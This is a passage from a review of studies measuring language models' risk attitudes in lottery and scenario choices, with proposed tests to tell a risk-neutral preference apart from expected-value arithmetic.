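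### The trend across OpenAI's models

The full-size OpenAI models in the stability study moved steadily towards expected value. The certainty equivalents in the table are averages over the versions of the task, and the coefficients come from the formula given earlier.

| Model | Certainty equivalent | r |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.57 tokens | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.29 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9.49 | 0.07 |

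Stability improved over the same generations, with a few exceptions among the smaller models. The smaller models' certainty equivalents also changed less regularly. For nano, the smallest size, the certainty equivalent fell from 8.97 tokens in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 for GPT-5.4, while for mini it rose from 7.23 to 10.02 between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. By GPT-5.6, the certainty equivalents for all three sizes were within half a token of the risk-neutral value.

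The two trends coincide, but this is only weak evidence that calculation caused both, because much else about the models changed over these generations. The early models provide more direct evidence, because they were closer to risk-neutral when the prompt asked them to explain their thinking before answering. Mikaelson and colleagues infer that answering immediately makes it harder for a model to calculate the expected value and compare it with the certain amount.

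But the calculation here is half of 20, which GPT-4.1 could presumably do without writing anything down. Asking for reasoning may instead lead the model to treat the row as a problem to solve. Either way, if a model is cautious without reasoning and risk-neutral with it, the two prompts don't measure the same risk attitude.

Two studies of GPT-4o show a similar contrast. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) asked the model for its certainty equivalents for a series of gambles and concluded that it was a risk-neutral rational agent. Yet its average u in Mikaelson and colleagues' 21 conditions was only 0.17. A request for a certainty equivalent may prompt the model to calculate the expected value, while a choice within a story gives it other things to consider. The gambles and prompts also differed, so the form of the question may not be the only cause.

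*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* also found that prompts describing a personality could shift GPT-4o from its default risk neutrality to risk aversion or risk seeking. Of the personality traits, openness to experience had the largest effect.

### What models write when they depart from expected value

Mikaelson and colleagues examined the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices of the option with the lower expected value. These came from an older and a newer model in each of seven families, in the realistic scenarios and in the token lottery with money at stake. Two language models from other developers coded each reply without being told which model had written it. The researchers kept a category only if the coders' Cohen's kappa was at least 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

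Eleven of the fourteen models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these replies. Miscalculation accounted for at most 5% of any model's departures, except in the GLM family, where it reached 11%. Most of the older models therefore identified the option with the higher expected value and chose the other one, usually because of something in the scenario.

The exceptions were GPT-5.6, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which stated an expected value in 62%, 52% and 31% of their departures, respectively. This matters because the OpenAI models show the clearest trend towards neutrality. Across all replies in the analysis, GPT-4o stated an expected value in 54% and GPT-5.6 in 94%. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that newer models are more consistent because they act on the expected value, and that older ones could already compute it. In the GPT family, the newer model may also calculate it more often,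 although a model can calculate a figure without writing it down.

The coders also read 6,311 replies that followed expected value. In all seven families, the newer model was more likely to ignore the scenario completely, and in the GPT family the share of replies that did so rose from 35% to 93%. This favours the arithmetic explanation, because a pension fund manager would normally ask whether to maximise the average return.

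A model could also consider the scenario and decide it makes no difference. The coders tried to identify replies that deliberately set the scenario aside, but their agreement was only 0.22, so the study doesn't report the result. That category would have come closest to separating a considered risk-neutral choice from plain arithmetic. Even reliable coding would describe only what models write, which may not be how they decide.

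#### Claude Opus 5

Claude Opus 5, which was not among the fourteen models, is the exception to the trend towards risk neutrality. In the replies that Mikaelson and colleagues describe, it treats a higher expected value as one reason to take the gamble, then considers who would bear a loss, what the law requires, and whether twice the payoff is worth twice as much. It does this even when it chooses the gamble, so its risk-neutral choices also involve more than comparing expected values. This suggests that more capable models don't inevitably become risk neutral.

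Two of its replies show how much a calculation can depend on judgement. Both answer the row of the pension fund scenario that offers a choice between a certain 5% a year and the gamble on 12% or 2%. In one, the model chose the certain return and argued that a CRRA coefficient of about 5 favours it. In the other, it chose the gamble and argued that the gamble is worth a certain 5.9% a year even with a coefficient of 10.

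The two replies differ mainly because one applied the utility function to the total after ten years and the other applied it to one year's growth. Over ten years, one dollar grows to $1.63 at the certain return, and to $3.11 or $1.22 with the gamble. If utility depends on these final amounts, the two options are equally good at an r of about 2.8, so a chooser with an r of 5 should take the certain return. The 5.9% figure comes from applying the function to one year's growth, a factor of 1.12 or 1.02.

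### Reasoning models, conversational models and human-like answers

In the lottery choices that Ge and colleagues collected, the correlation with an expected-value maximiser's choices was between 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models and below 0.5 for the conversational ones. It was 0.14 for people, probably because the researchers had picked lotteries on which people tend to depart from expected value.

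The best evidence on the cause comes from three pairs of related open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B). In each pair, the version trained for mathematics or reasoning was closer to expected value than the version trained to follow instructions. Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of the later training stages and suggest that the difference may arise in supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers.

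This fits the explanation that the model is calculating expected values, since a model trained on worked mathematics problems may treat any question with numbers as another problem to solve. But training could also have changed how the model values risky options, and the choices alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Mild risk aversion can easily be mistaken for risk neutrality in the same data, because with only three pairs of lotteries, a slightly curved utility function can predict almost the same choices as expected value. Ge and colleagues fitted a utility curve whose exponent is 1 for a risk-neutral chooser. The exponents were between 0.81 and 0.87 for the three leading reasoning models and 0.87 for the human group. The reasoning models differed from people mainly in how decisively they chose.

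Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, seem to report the opposite trend. They asked twelve models six classic questions about preferences, 100 times each, and found that newer or larger models gave more human-like answers. Claude 2 mostly gave the typical human answer to one question, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four.

However, the newest models they tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o and the Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 families. OpenAI's full-size models moved towards risk neutrality mostly after that, between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. Models may have become more human-like up to about GPT-4 and then moved towards expected value. Confirming this would require putting the same questions to both groups of models.

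A human-like answer can also be consistent with expected value. In one of the questions, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between a certain gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000. In a second version, it has received $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. The possible final amounts are the same in both versions, but most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues count the certain option in both as the rational answer. But every option has an expected final amount of $1,500, so any pattern of answers is compatible with expected value.

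Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the models' answers by telling each model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. This raised the share of rational answers on preference questions by 4.3%. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not reduce the biases further, so spelling out the calculation was not enough to make models of that generation choose by it.

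### Four tests and what they can separate

The table shows what each explanation predicts for a model that looks risk neutral on an ordinary price list. The bridge in the second row stays open only if the model ends up with at least 6 tokens.

| Test | Risk-neutral preference | Arithmetic on the printed numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the options without numbers | Takes the option with the higher average | Has nothing to calculate and falls back on a default |
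| Say that the tokens keep a bridge open | Takes the certain amount from 6 tokens upwards | Still switches near 10 tokens |
| Require an immediate answer to a harder calculation | Makes errors in both directions | May shift towards a default, such as caution |
| Remove the risk but keep the calculation | Switches at 10 tokens | Switches at 10 tokens |

#### Remove the numbers

Ge and colleagues replaced stated probabilities with a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 still chose much like an expected-value maximizer, but the conversational models and most of the open reasoning models moved much further from that behavior.

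A model can still average a list of payoffs, so the results for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 fit both a risk-neutral preference and an expected-value calculation. A stricter version would describe the options only in words. For example, one box always holds a moderate number of tokens, while another sometimes holds many and sometimes hardly any, but holds slightly more on average. A risk-neutral chooser takes the second box. If a model that looked neutral on the numerical list consistently takes the first one, in both option orders and several wordings, it is probably somewhat risk-averse in a way the numerical list didn't detect. However, such a question has no switching point, so it can't produce a coefficient.

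#### State a purpose that makes caution sensible

The bridge test adds one sentence to the token list. Taking 5 certain tokens guarantees that the bridge closes, so the lottery is the better choice. Taking 6 or more certain tokens keeps the bridge open, while the lottery closes it half the time. A model that takes the purpose into account has a recorded certainty equivalent of 5.5 tokens, compared with about 9.5 for one that only compares the printed amounts.

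Passing the test rules out only the simplest expected-value calculation. A model could also pass by calculating the chance that the bridge stays open, so a pass does not show that it dislikes risk. A control version should make it sensible to choose by the average, for instance by saying that 1,000 bridges each face a separate coin flip and share all the tokens. A model that becomes cautious whenever a prompt mentions a bridge will fail the control.

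The pension scenario is the closest existing example. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted a certain 5.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash a certain 5%, although the alternative averaged 7%, and both wrote that they were protecting the teachers' pensions. So neither model always picks the option with the higher average. The growing caution of frontier models at high stakes is similar evidence, because the prompt in that experiment gave the expected value. But the pension scenario was the only one of the thirteen that shifted these two models, and they may have learned the standard advice on pensions as another procedure to apply.

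Some of the other scenarios gave little reason for caution. In the medical one, the certain treatment adds 8.5 years of life on average, while the alternative adds 15 years for half of the patients and 2 years for the other half. Across many patients, the alternative is also almost certain to add about 8.5 years on average. A policymaker who cares about total years of life faces almost no risk, so a model's choice based on the average is not evidence that it ignores the purpose.

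#### Compare answers with and without reasoning

The experimenter can run the same list twice, once asking for an immediate one-letter answer and once asking for written reasoning first. The numbers should be hard to multiply without written steps. For example, a 37% chance of 418 tokens has an expected value of 154.66.

If a model is risk neutral but imprecise at arithmetic, its choice curve should be flatter when it answers immediately and should still cross 50% near 155 tokens. If the crossing falls to 120 tokens, the neutral result depended on the written calculation. The test works only for models that can answer without reasoning.

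The model must reason before it chooses, because an explanation written afterwards cannot affect the choice. Ge and colleagues found that asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models towards expected value, while asking for a mathematical one often moved them part of the way back. If the models mainly had trouble with the calculation, the mathematical explanation should have helped more. But the experiment did not separate explanations written before the choice from those written after it.

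#### Remove the risk and keep the calculation

Oprea (2024) gave people riskless versions of lotteries. For the token list, the experimenter can describe ten cards, five worth 20 tokens and five worth nothing. In the risky version, the model receives the value of one card drawn at random. In the riskless version, it receives the average value of all ten cards, which is always 10 tokens. Both versions require the same calculation, but a model that accepts less than 10 tokens in the riskless version has made a mistake, whatever its attitude to risk.

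| Risky version | Riskless version | What the pair suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 tokens | 10 tokens | Caution about risk |
| 7.5 | 7.5 | An error in valuing the cards, which a price list would report as an r of 0.29 |
| 7.5 | 9 | Some of each |
| 10 | 10 | A neutral preference or arithmetic |

The experimenter should also ask, in a fresh context, how many tokens the riskless option pays, because a model might mistake the average for a random draw.

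This test is most useful for models that depart from expected value, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 5, because it shows whether their apparent caution is related to risk. It cannot explain why a model that switches at 10 tokens in both versions is neutral. The bridge test is more informative for such a model, because the option with the larger average is the wrong choice there.
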